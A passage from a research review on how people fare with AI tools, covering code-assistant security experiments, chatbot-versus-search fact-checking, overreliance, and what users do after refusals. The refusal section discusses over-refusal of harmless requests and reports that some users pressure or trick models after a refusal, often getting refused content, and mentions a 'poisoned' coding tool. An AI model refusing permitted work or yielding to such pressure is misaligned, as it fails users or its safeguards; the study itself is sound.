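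The same caution applies to the findings on how people prompted the assistant. Most participants rephrased their requests at some point. Those who included some of their own code, or who changed the assistant's "temperature" (a setting that makes its output more varied), tended to get more secure results. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed the temperature gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who didn't. People who repeatedly used the assistant's output as their next prompt often accepted the result, but it was less likely to be secure.

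Perry and colleagues suggest that adjusting the temperature setting might help people write safer code, but acknowledge that people who are comfortable with programming tools may both adjust the settings and write safer code. Participants chose their own prompts and settings, so the researchers can't separate these explanations. Only about 4% of participants mentioned security in a prompt.

### The experiment that found almost none

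In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues found no clear harm to security from AI suggestions. They randomly assigned students to write a shopping-list program with or without suggestions from code-cushman-001, a less powerful OpenAI model. Of the 105 students who signed up, 58 finished, 29 in each group. Students had two weeks to write 11 functions in C, a language that makes it easy to mishandle the computer's memory. Three of the researchers then read all the programs without knowing which group they came from and marked the security bugs they found.

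The main measure was the number of severe bugs per line of code. With so few participants, failing to find a difference would have proved little, so the team used a non-inferiority test, a stricter method from drug trials. This tests whether the data rule out more than a set amount of harm, here a bug rate 10% higher than the control group's. The data ruled this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06).

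The 10% is the most harm the researchers were prepared to tolerate, and they did not observe a 10% increase. The assisted group had up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line but slightly more per function (2.21 against 2.09 in functions that compiled). These opposite results are what one would expect if the assistant made little difference.

The team also had the model write the program alone. They asked it for one function at a time and accepted the first version that compiled. They checked five of these programs by hand and found 2.02 severe bugs per compiling function. So students without the assistant, students with it, and the model alone all wrote about equally buggy code.

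In the assisted group, people wrote 60% of the code themselves, and that part contained 63% of the bugs. This helps explain why the assistant had so little effect. If a model makes mistakes about as often as the person using it, replacing some of the person's code with the model's won't change the total number of bugs much.

The students still accepted many bad suggestions. One common bug was storing the memory address of an item's name instead of a copy of the name, which fails if the program later reuses that memory. For 17 of the 24 assisted students with this bug, it first appeared in a suggestion. One student received it in 69 suggestions, accepted five of them and ended up with four copies of the bug.

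### Why the two experiments differ

The experiments differed in so many ways that their results can't show which difference mattered most.

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47, mostly students | 58, nearly all students |
| Model | codex-davinci-002 | code-cushman-001 (less powerful) |
| How people used it | Typed requests in a separate window | Accepted or ignored suggestions while typing |
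| Tasks | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | One program in C |
| Time allowed | Two hours | Two weeks |
| Main measure | Share of answers with no security mistakes | Severe bugs per line of code |

The participants were similar, so they probably don't account for much of the disagreement. The choice of language and task is a more likely explanation. In Perry's experiment, people with the assistant were less likely to write a secure answer on every task except the only one in C, so the two experiments roughly agree on C.

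Looking back at his study in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) points out that programmers make so many mistakes in C, with or without an assistant, that these can hide any difference between the groups. He adds that the answer could be the opposite for code that handles a website's logins and databases. Perry's database task was of this kind, though the evidence of harm there is weak.

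The results may also differ because the studies measured security differently. In Perry's signing task, choosing one unsafe library was enough to make an answer insecure, and an assistant often makes that choice for the user. A shopping-list program in C has dozens of places for small errors, and a bad suggestion adds only one or two bugs to a long list. There may also be no real disagreement, since Perry's pooled estimate is just compatible with no effect.

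Sandoval also warns against reading "no worse than control" as "safe", because both groups wrote plenty of bugs. Counting bugs per line also ignores how much code people produce. Students with the assistant completed more functions that compiled (204 against 139), and those functions contained more severe bugs in total (451 against 290). Whether this counts as harm depends on whether somebody would have written the extra functions anyway. If so, the assistant only sped up the work, but if not, it added to the amount of insecure software.

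### What was and wasn't reversed

Neither experiment found a baseline reversal, because nobody had shown beforehand that the early Codex models wrote secure code. Pearce's test had found the opposite for Copilot. Perry and colleagues found probable harm of a kind that this test had already given people reason to expect. They also found false confidence among participants, which a test without users can't detect. Good scores on benchmarks of whether code works don't change this, because those benchmarks don't test security.

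*Lost at C* departs further from what the test suggested. Students with an assistant did about as well as those without one, though the finding that 40% of Copilot's programs were vulnerable might have suggested they would do much worse. The test was sound, but it had no human baseline, and students without an assistant made many severe mistakes.

None of the experiments described here could show a ranking reversal either, because none scored two models for security and then compared the software that people wrote with each. The closest may be a study of 30 professional developers by Oh and colleagues. Those who used a tool that had been "poisoned" to suggest insecure code were more likely to write insecure code. The worse tool led to the worse outcome, which is the opposite of a ranking reversal. But sabotage changes quality far more than the modest improvements that are most likely to cause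 reversals.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), the source of the summary of Oh's study, compared two versions of Google's Gemini. The researchers hired freelance developers to write part of a website where users could register, log in and save links. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Gemini and one used the paid version, which ran on a different model. Each group had 53 members after the researchers excluded people who used the wrong tools. They scored the security of every working program from 0 to 5, giving one point for each of five common flaws the developer had avoided.

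The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version. After adjustment for experience and other factors, the difference between the paid version and no AI was just short of significant (p = 0.065), and the difference between the two versions was far from significant (p = 0.68). Nothing here suggests that the paid version made developers careless. Developers also trusted the two versions about equally. But the team didn't test the security of either model on its own, so we don't know which would have scored better that way.

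Gemini's effect varied widely between flaws, which the averages conceal. Among developers without AI, 40% stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% of those with free Gemini and 20% of those with the paid version. SQL injection flaws were also less common with Gemini (7% with the free version and 14% with the paid one, against 21% without AI), whereas in Perry's experiment they were more common with the assistant. But Gemini made almost no difference to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website tricks a user's browser into sending commands to a site where the user is logged in. At least 93% of the programs in every group were vulnerable to it.

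### Professionals with a newer Copilot

Mousavi and colleagues also studied working developers, and found that Copilot helped them finish a difficult task but did not make the result secure. Each of the 44 developers completed one Java task with a version of Copilot that ran on GPT-4o and another without AI, knowing that the researchers would check their code for security. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the harder one was to let a program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account with the user's permission.

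Everyone completed the connection task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. None of the programs the team checked for security was fully secure. Every connection program, for example, failed to check that the certificate it received belonged to the server it was meant to reach, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could have intercepted the data.

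This result shows no security benefit from AI, but it is weak evidence. If nobody writes a secure program without AI, the share of secure programs can't fall, so it can't show whether an assistant does harm. Counts of individual mistakes are more informative, and they were nearly the same in both groups. In the connection task, 18 developers with Copilot and 19 without it chose an outdated security standard or specified none.

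Overconfidence was common with or without AI. Developers disagreed that they had solved the task securely in only 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it, a difference that could be chance. Jost's developers rated their programs' security fairly highly, averaging between 5.2 and 5.5 out of 7 in all three groups, though the programs typically avoided only about two of the five flaws. An assistant may increase false confidence, as Perry found, but much of that confidence exists without one.

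Only two of Mousavi's developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked it to review the Gmail program and got sensible advice, including storing credentials more safely, but finished without acting on it. The other told Copilot that it was a security expert, but Copilot's first attempt still contained all three mistakes found in the connection task. When the developer asked it to double-check, it corrected one.

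The researchers then added the same request to the end of 38 saved conversations, asking Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. This is better evidence about prompts than Perry's correlations, because the researchers, not the participants, chose the wording. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 programs with an outdated or unspecified security standard and 42% of those that failed to check the server's identity. But it didn't fix or mention three of the flaws in the Gmail programs. The exercise measured only what Copilot wrote, which people don't always use, as the developer who ignored its advice shows.

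### Code in real projects

Records from real projects avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment, but they usually lack a comparison group. For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), Fu and colleagues collected AI-generated code that developers had used in projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Mousavi's summary, about 30% of the snippets contained security weaknesses, of 43 types. Developers had chosen to keep this code, so the weaknesses remained after whatever checking they did. The figure doesn't show whether the same developers would have written safer code themselves.

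Without an AI assistant, developers might well have copied code that was just as insecure. Perry and colleagues cite a 2017 study which found that 15.4% of Android apps contained code copied from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and that 97.9% of those apps had vulnerabilities, whether or not the copied code caused them. Jost and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which developers who used Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. An assistant could therefore improve the security of code written by developers who would otherwise use Stack Overflow, but reduce it for those who would otherwise read the documentation.

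In *Insecure by design?*, Glas, Nirschl and colleagues (2026) argue that people with little experience can now produce working software without knowing how to tell whether it is secure, so they treat working code as good enough. This is plausible, but the paper is a briefing based on earlier research and doesn't test the claim.

Jost's results point the other way, at least for people who can already program. Developers with no background in security scored 1.80 without AI and 2.68 with paid Gemini, while those with such a background scored 1.81 and 2.00. Each group had only about 20 to 30 members, and they had years of programming experience, so the results provide little evidence about complete beginners. Someone who can't program at all may not have been able to make an app without AI, and an experiment that compares finished programs would miss the harm from insecure apps that exist only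 because of AI.

None of these experiments used a coding agent, which can edit many files, run the program and fix errors before a person looks at the result. The closest was the part of *Lost at C* in which the model wrote the program alone. If people accept nearly everything an agent writes, the security of the finished software will depend mostly on the agent, and model-level tests could predict it better than they did for the 2022 tools. The tests would still have to use realistic requests, which seldom mention security.

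The numbers from 2022 are therefore a poor guide to current tools. Codex completed text and often needed careful prompting to write in the right language, while GPT-4o could find and fix some of its own security mistakes on request. Developers' behaviour changed less. With both models, hardly anyone asked about security, and most people who had written insecure code didn't realize it.

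## Experiments on finding and checking information

People who look something up with a chatbot would usually have used a search engine otherwise, so search is a fairly clear baseline for comparison. Researchers began running randomized comparisons of the two in 2023. The models in those early experiments are now obsolete and their error rates are out of date, but the records of what people did with a wrong answer are still useful.

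### Choosing a car with a chatbot or a search engine

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from the spring of 2023. In the first, 90 people imagined running a delivery service and picked one SUV from each of five pairs. The right answer was the car with more cargo space for its length. Participants researched the cars with either a search engine built on Bing or a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered each query in sentences but couldn't hold a conversation.

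Four of the five comparisons were easy for the model. In the fifth, GPT-3.5 tended to give the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller.

| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per choice | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right on the four easy comparisons | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right on the 4Runner comparison | 93% | 47% |
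| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On the easy comparisons, the model saved people a lot of time but did not make them more accurate. The researchers picked the 4Runner knowing that the model tended to get it wrong, so a test containing the same question would have predicted the harm. The 4Runner result is therefore not a baseline reversal, although it looks like one.

Whether people are better off with such a tool depends on how often they ask questions like the 4Runner one. Based on the figures in the table, the tool's users would do worse than the search group if more than about 6% of questions were of this kind. The true threshold could be lower, since the tool's small lead on the easy comparisons could be due to chance. The share in the experiment was 20%, but the researchers chose that figure, so it isn't evidence of how often such questions come up in ordinary use.

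Of the 51 people with the tool, 30 asked only one question about the last pair of cars. The tool gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. The other seven got a correct answer and chose the right one. Another 10 asked two questions, and six of them chose correctly. The remaining 11 asked four or more, got accurate answers and chose correctly. Everyone's choice followed from the tool's answers, and nobody who received a wrong answer tried again.

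Most of the 23 had pasted the question from their instructions, while the seven tended to put it in their own words. Rewording happened to avoid the mistake, but there is no sign that people did it as a precaution. The tool's users rated its reliability about as highly as the other group rated the search engine's. They relied on it too much and apparently didn't notice anything had gone wrong.

### Judging claims and headlines

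A chatbot can also help people check something they have already read. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a collection whose contributors tried to write statements that would fool people. One group saw only the claims. Three other groups saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) based on them, or both. A fifth group saw ChatGPT argue both that the claim was true and that it was false.

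ChatGPT's ordinary explanations reached the right verdict for 78% of the claims. The table splits people's accuracy by whether that verdict was right.

| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
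| Passages and explanation | | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Arguments for both sides | | 73% | 56% | |

People were clearly more accurate with ChatGPT's explanations than with the claim alone. They were no more accurate with the explanations than with the passages, but they finished in less than half the time. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help at all. The aid helped on average but did harm when it failed, which was also the pattern among the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

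These figures also suggest that a better model could make explanations more useful than passages. If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same, they would score higher with explanations than with passages once ChatGPT was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. Even if they accepted every wrong verdict, they would still score about 83% with explanations. The lack of benefit in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to current models. However, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and the passages came from a retrieval program, not from participants' own searches.

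Some participants caught ChatGPT's mistakes, most often because its explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said that a claim about the death and burial of Charles Evans Hughes was false, then gave details that confirmed it. Better models presumably contradict themselves less often, so people would lose one of the few clues they used successfully.

In an experiment DeVerna and colleagues published in 2024, ChatGPT recognized 90% of false news headlines, but people who saw its assessments became no better on average at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by people did help. Under the definitions used here, ChatGPT's result is a no-benefit result. The 90% score made the model look more useful than it was because it covered only false headlines, and the model was often unsure or wrong about true ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT labelled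 them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

### Where chatbots did as well as search, or better

The largest comparison here is a set of randomized trials, reported by Luettgau and colleagues in 2025, in which 2,858 people in the UK researched political issues using either a chatbot or ordinary internet search. Chatbots increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones as much as search did. The result held across different issues and models.

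This experiment also found no benefit, but its result is reassuring for anyone worried that chatbots will leave voters misinformed. It is also stronger evidence about everyday questions than the car experiment, because it involved about 30 times as many people, used more recent models, and didn't depend on a question that the model was known to get wrong.

Skilled people working with AI can also do better than either would alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied nine teams of experienced trivia players at two tournaments. For each bonus question, a team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Teams missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and gave up a correct answer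 because of the AI in 1.7%. When neither the players nor the AI had the right answer at first, teams still reached it 5.5% of the time.

These players had more reason and more ability to question the AI than most people who look something up. The organizers also made teamwork look good by commissioning questions on which human and AI strengths would complement each other, and they didn't compare the AI with a search engine. But the players rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, so overreliance isn't inevitable. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may have helped, but every team did this, so the tournaments can't show what difference it made.

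*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarizes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 994 students practised mathematics with or without tutoring programs based on GPT-4. A basic version raised performance during practice by 48%, but in later tests without AI its users did 17% worse than students who had never had it. If the aim of practice is to learn, this comes close to a baseline reversal. A second version with safeguards for learning raised practice performance by 127% and avoided much of the later harm, so the outcome depended on more than the model.

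### Stated uncertainty

Developers can try to reduce overreliance by having a chatbot show when it is unsure. Spatharioti and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, in which 120 people compared cars with a tool based on GPT-3. Some participants saw plain text. Others saw red highlights on measurements to which the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less, and some of this second group also saw green highlights on the other measurements. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair of cars, which it was likely to answer incorrectly and with low confidence.

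On that last pair, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% with red highlights and 58% with both colours. Highlights worked because they prompted people to ask again. Among those who began with a complete question, 2 of 19 people with plain text asked a meaningful follow-up, compared with 15 of 31 with highlights. People who saw highlights followed up much less often on the previous pair, where the answers were right (5 of 24), so they weren't double-checking everything.

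The researchers had set up the tool so that it rarely highlighted a correct number in red or left a wrong one unmarked, but real models can be confidently wrong. At one of Gor's tournaments, after the opening of a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team asked to mute the AI for the rest of the game. In general, when players and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost useless for deciding who was right.

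The confidence score is also more useful on some tasks than on others. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how often GPT-5-mini's confidence score was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score would get 100% on this measure and a useless one 50%. On a mixed set of 191 difficult questions, the best scores reached about 80%. On questions about whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously, no method of measuring confidence did noticeably better than 50%, so colouring those answers red and green would not have helped people tell which were right.

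A chatbot can also express uncertainty in words. Spatharioti and colleagues note that earlier research found this can reduce overreliance, depending on the wording. In the main experiment on this, from 2024, Kim and colleagues showed 404 people answers from a fictional AI search engine to medical questions. Answers that opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to agree with the AI and more accurate overall. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

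So hedging can reduce overreliance, though it didn't eliminate it. DeVerna's result suggests how hedging can fail. Someone who already doubts a false headline may doubt it less if the model's answer is "unsure". A test that counts every expression of uncertainty as cautious would miss this.

Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues (not the team that ran the Chinese health chatbot trial) in which people became more confident in their own judgement when an AI expressed more confidence. The effect continued after the AI was removed, and immediate feedback on people's answers only partly reduced it.

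### Warnings and the implied truth effect

Warnings on some false statements can make those without one look more reliable. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues showed this with news headlines and called it the implied truth effect. When the researchers put warnings on some false headlines, people believed those headlines less, but they believed the unlabelled false headlines slightly more than people who saw no warnings. A reader may reasonably assume that somebody has checked every headline and that those without a warning passed. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared, because a missing label no longer suggested approval.

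An invented example shows when the increased belief in unflagged statements would outweigh the benefit of the warnings. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 false statements and people believe half of them. A warning lowers belief in a flagged statement from 50% to 30%, but raises belief in each unflagged one from 50% to 55%. If the chatbot flags 60 of the 100, people end up believing 40 falsehoods, down from 50. If it flags only 10, they believe 52 or 53. In this example, the warnings lead people to believe more falsehoods if they cover less than 20% of the false statements.

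A model-level test that gave credit for each correct warning would rank the chatbot with 10 warnings above the one with none, even though people would be worse off using the first. This ranking reversal is most likely when warnings catch few errors, and a developer can't tell from the number of correct warnings alone how many errors went unflagged.

None of the experiments described here has shown the implied truth effect for chatbots. The closest is Spatharioti's comparison of red highlights alone with red and green together. People who saw only red highlights might have taken unmarked numbers as approved. They chose correctly slightly less often (53% against 58%), but a gap that small could easily be chance. They also rated the tool's reliability slightly lower than people who saw plain text did, whereas a general increase in trust would have raised their ratings. But the experiment wasn't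 designed to test for the effect, because its mistakes mostly appeared in red. A proper test would show mistakes without warnings both to people who see warnings elsewhere and to people who don't.

A general disclaimer, such as a line under every answer saying that the chatbot can make mistakes, shouldn't cause this problem because it applies equally to every answer, but it also can't help people decide which answers to check. None of these experiments tested such a disclaimer separately, so they don't show whether it makes people more careful or whether people stop noticing it.

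### Explanations

People often ask an AI to explain its answer so they can judge it, but a good explanation can also make a wrong answer persuasive. Participants in Si's experiment said ChatGPT's explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the passages, even if the quotations or reasoning were wrong. In a 301-person experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, summarized by Koch, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

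Making people more sceptical of a model can also lead them to reject its correct answers. In Si's experiment, showing people arguments for both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's ordinary verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. ChatGPT was right far more often than wrong, so by a rough calculation, overall accuracy was about 69% with both sides and about 75% with one. The feature reduced overreliance but probably made people less accurate, although with only 16 people in each group, the overall difference could be due to chance. The trade-off gets worse as models improve, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to doubt.

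Giving people both the passages and the explanation produced 87% and 43% in the two columns, or roughly 77% overall. This was slightly more than either alone, but Si and colleagues found no significant gain. People also took as long as they did with the passages alone, so reading all the evidence used up most of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

Other explanations do help. Gor's trivia players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. Koch also cites research by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped people decide when to delegate to an AI, as long as the explanations showed how the AI's reasoning differed from their own. In both cases, people could compare the explanation with something they already had. The law students checking debt cases could make a similar comparison, because the assistant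 quoted a document they could open.

### How people respond to errors they have seen

Most people learn how reliable a chatbot is by watching it succeed and fail, but an AI model may solve a problem that most people find hard and then get a simple one wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complicated. Participants then bid real money to use the AI themselves, for a prize of 50 cents if it succeeded.

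The more errors people had seen, the less they bid: an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made little difference. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could be due to chance.

Participants also reacted weakly to the number of errors in the demonstration. If they expected the same success rate themselves, a chance at the prize was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. This comparison is loose because their own tasks and prompts could have turned out differently. Still, the weak reaction doesn't fit well with the kind of ranking reversal in which a better AI makes people much less careful. From the worst version to the best, errors fell to a fifth while bids rose by less than a third.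 However, bids don't measure whether people check the AI's work, and participants had no chance to check anything because they saw their results only at the end.

Xu and colleagues came closer to measuring how often people accept wrong answers. They used questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, and showed people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

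The people described by the second figure weren't measurably worse off for seeing the model's suggestions. When the model was wrong, people who saw its suggestions were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 19.3% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. These questions were so hard that most people would have got them wrong anyway. When the model was right, its suggestions raised accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. Over all 122 questions in the main analysis, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the model's own 37.7%. The control group was a demanding comparison, because its members could search the internet and use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them entirely.

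Results for looking up facts were worse than the average. Xu and colleagues also compared the majority answers of people with and without suggestions on each of the full set of 191 questions. On eight of the 30 questions that required a factual search, most people were right without suggestions but wrong when the model gave them a wrong one. On only one did a correct suggestion change the majority answer from wrong to right. On questions about long texts, wrong suggestions changed the majority answer from right to wrong once, and correct suggestions changed it from wrong to right ten times. People can check a suggestion about a story by going back to the relevant page, but to check an isolated fact they have to do the search that the suggestion seemed to make unnecessary.

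## Usage records: what people do after a refusal

Everyone in the experiments so far got some kind of answer. When a model refuses a risky request, a safety test counts the refusal as a success but doesn't measure what happens afterward. The person still has the problem or plan that made them ask, and may take it somewhere better or worse.

### When refusing is safer

Suppose someone with a blocked drain asks a chatbot whether they can pour a second cleaner on top of the first. If the chatbot answers, the chance of harm is h, since the answer may be wrong or the user may misread it. If it refuses, a share d of users go to another source, such as a forum, where the chance of harm is k. The rest do without an answer, and their chance of harm is u. Refusing is safer than answering only if:

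dk + (1 − d)u < h

If h is 1%, k is 4% and u is 0 (because everyone who goes without an answer leaves the drain alone), refusing is safer as long as fewer than 25% of refused users go to the forum. If 10% go, the average chance of harm after a refusal is 0.4%. If 40% go, it is 1.6%, so answering would have been safer.

Some people who go without an answer will guess instead of leaving the drain alone. If that makes u 0.5%, the threshold drops from 25% to about 14%. If u is 1% or more, refusing is never safer in this example. But if neither the other source nor going without an answer is more dangerous than the chatbot, refusing adds no harm, however many people switch.

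The left-hand side of the condition is close to what would happen without the model, so refusing is safer only when an answer would leave people worse off than having no model. If a developer makes a model stricter and the extra refusals fail this condition, the stricter model ranks as safer in tests but is less safe in use, which is a ranking reversal.

Some refused users ask the same model again and get an answer. Their risk is about h, as it would be if the model had answered the first time, so they reduce the effect of a refusal without changing its direction.

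People who go elsewhere may also differ from those who give up. Imagine that 90 of 100 people who ask for something dangerous are only curious and pose no risk, while the other ten mean to act on the answer and each have a 10% chance of causing harm. The average risk from answering is 1%. If only those ten go elsewhere, and their risk there is 12%, the average across all 100 after a refusal is 1.2%. Refusing therefore raises the average risk, even though 90 people gave up. For this reason, k has to be the risk for the people who switch.

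### Whether people leave

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how refusals affect whether people continue a conversation. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply, so comparing refused users with answered ones would overstate the effect of refusals. With the open model Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but Kireyev attributes only about 3 of those points to the refusal.

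His method relies on chatbots generating their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In one of his examples, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with exactly the same request for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, and the model refused nine times and answered once. If chance decides who gets the refusal, any consistent difference in what people do next should come from the refusal itself.

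Exact repeats are too rare to support the whole analysis, so Kireyev also converted each opening request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and added a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. He used these to predict how likely the model was to refuse in its first reply, and how likely the user was to send another message after a refusal or after an answer. The estimates cover only requests with some sign of risk.

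He took the conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The first was gathered in 2023, and the WildChat conversations he used date from 2023 to mid-2025. Together they covered 15 models. Because some models appear in more than one sample, there were 19 possible estimates, and 13 of these were precise enough for the main results.

| Model | Sample | Change in share who continue, in points (95% interval) |
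|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky requests | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky requests | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky requests | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky requests | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
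| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky requests | −4.9 (−11.5 to 1.8) |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 (−6.4 to 0.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 (−2.4 to 0.4) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky requests | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) |
| Llama-13b (no safety training) | LMSYS | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.8) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky requests | 8.2 (−5.9 to 22.2) |

In the first seven rows, a refusal made people less likely to continue, by between 2.9 and 17.4 points. In the last six, Kireyev could not distinguish the effect from zero. Some of the intervals in those six rows are too wide to rule out a substantial loss, but the one for GPT-4.1-mini, the newest model, rules out a loss of even one point. The effect also depends on who is asking, since refusals by the same version of GPT-4o reduced the likelihood of continuing by 7.6 points in one sample and 2.9 in the other.

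The main assumption is that once the meaning and riskiness of a request are held fixed, nothing else affects both the refusal and the user's next step. This could be false if, for example, a model responds to a style of writing that the numbers don't capture, and people who write in that style are also quicker to leave. Such a hidden factor could overturn the results for four of the seven losses only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal, at least under one of Kireyev's two matching methods. The results for the other three losses are less secure.

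The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When Kireyev compared only pairs of very similar requests, the loss for the first GPT-4 was 30.6 points instead of 17.4, and the loss for the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was 3.8 instead of 9.8. The method also works badly for the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate.

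### Leaving a conversation isn't going elsewhere

We cannot estimate d, the share of refused users who go to another source, from these losses. Suppose that 30 people in 100 would send another message after an answer and 17 would after a refusal, a loss of 13 points. The 70 who leave after an answer may have what they wanted, but the 83 who leave after a refusal do not, and anywhere from none to all of them might look elsewhere. The 17 who stay after a refusal might also look elsewhere.

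Some people who left a conversation kept using the chatbot. In one of Kireyev's matched pairs, the same user sent GPT-4 Turbo the same question in two conversations, abandoning the one where the model refused and continuing the one where it answered. The records list these as separate conversations, so a user who closes a window and starts again counts as having left.

Kireyev also had a language model classify the messages people sent when they continued after a refusal. There were about 3,000 of these, from roughly 22,000 refused requests. Excluding blank messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% tried to pressure or trick the model into complying. Only 6.5% of messages sent after an answer tried to pressure or trick the model. Most people who continued after a refusal were therefore still seeking what the model had refused, and a developer would be wrong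 to take their continued use as a sign that they had accepted the refusal.

This persistence probably explains why refusals by GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared to make people more likely to continue. When Kireyev compared only requests from different users, the apparent increase shrank from 8.2 points to 1.9. In a spot check of one common kind of retry, the model often produced the content it had first refused.

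Both collections came from free research websites, and Kireyev warns that their users tend to be enthusiasts and people testing the models. A tester who never needed the answer may drop a refused request out of boredom. The records don't distinguish testers from people who need the answer, such as someone who has swallowed the wrong pills.

### The pull of a model that answers

People prefer an answer to a refusal when they see both. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a person types a request, sees replies from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time overall, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data, won 16% of the time.

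Voters were only slightly more forgiving of refusals when a request was clearly sensitive. Ethical refusals won 11% of votes when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the request, and 7% when it didn't. The unflagged requests made up 70% of the total and included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Much of the dislike may therefore be for refusals that didn't protect anyone.

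Voting takes little effort when both replies are already on the screen, so someone who votes for an answer over a refusal might not bother to open another website to get one. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, come closer to studying displacement. They use votes from the same site, by then called LMArena, to model which language models people would choose for safe and for risky requests. Companies' proprietary models gave better replies and held larger market shares, but refused more. According to their model, this strictness lets lower-quality open-source models compete for the risky requests. If every developer had to follow the same moderation policy, the proprietary models could gain an even larger share.

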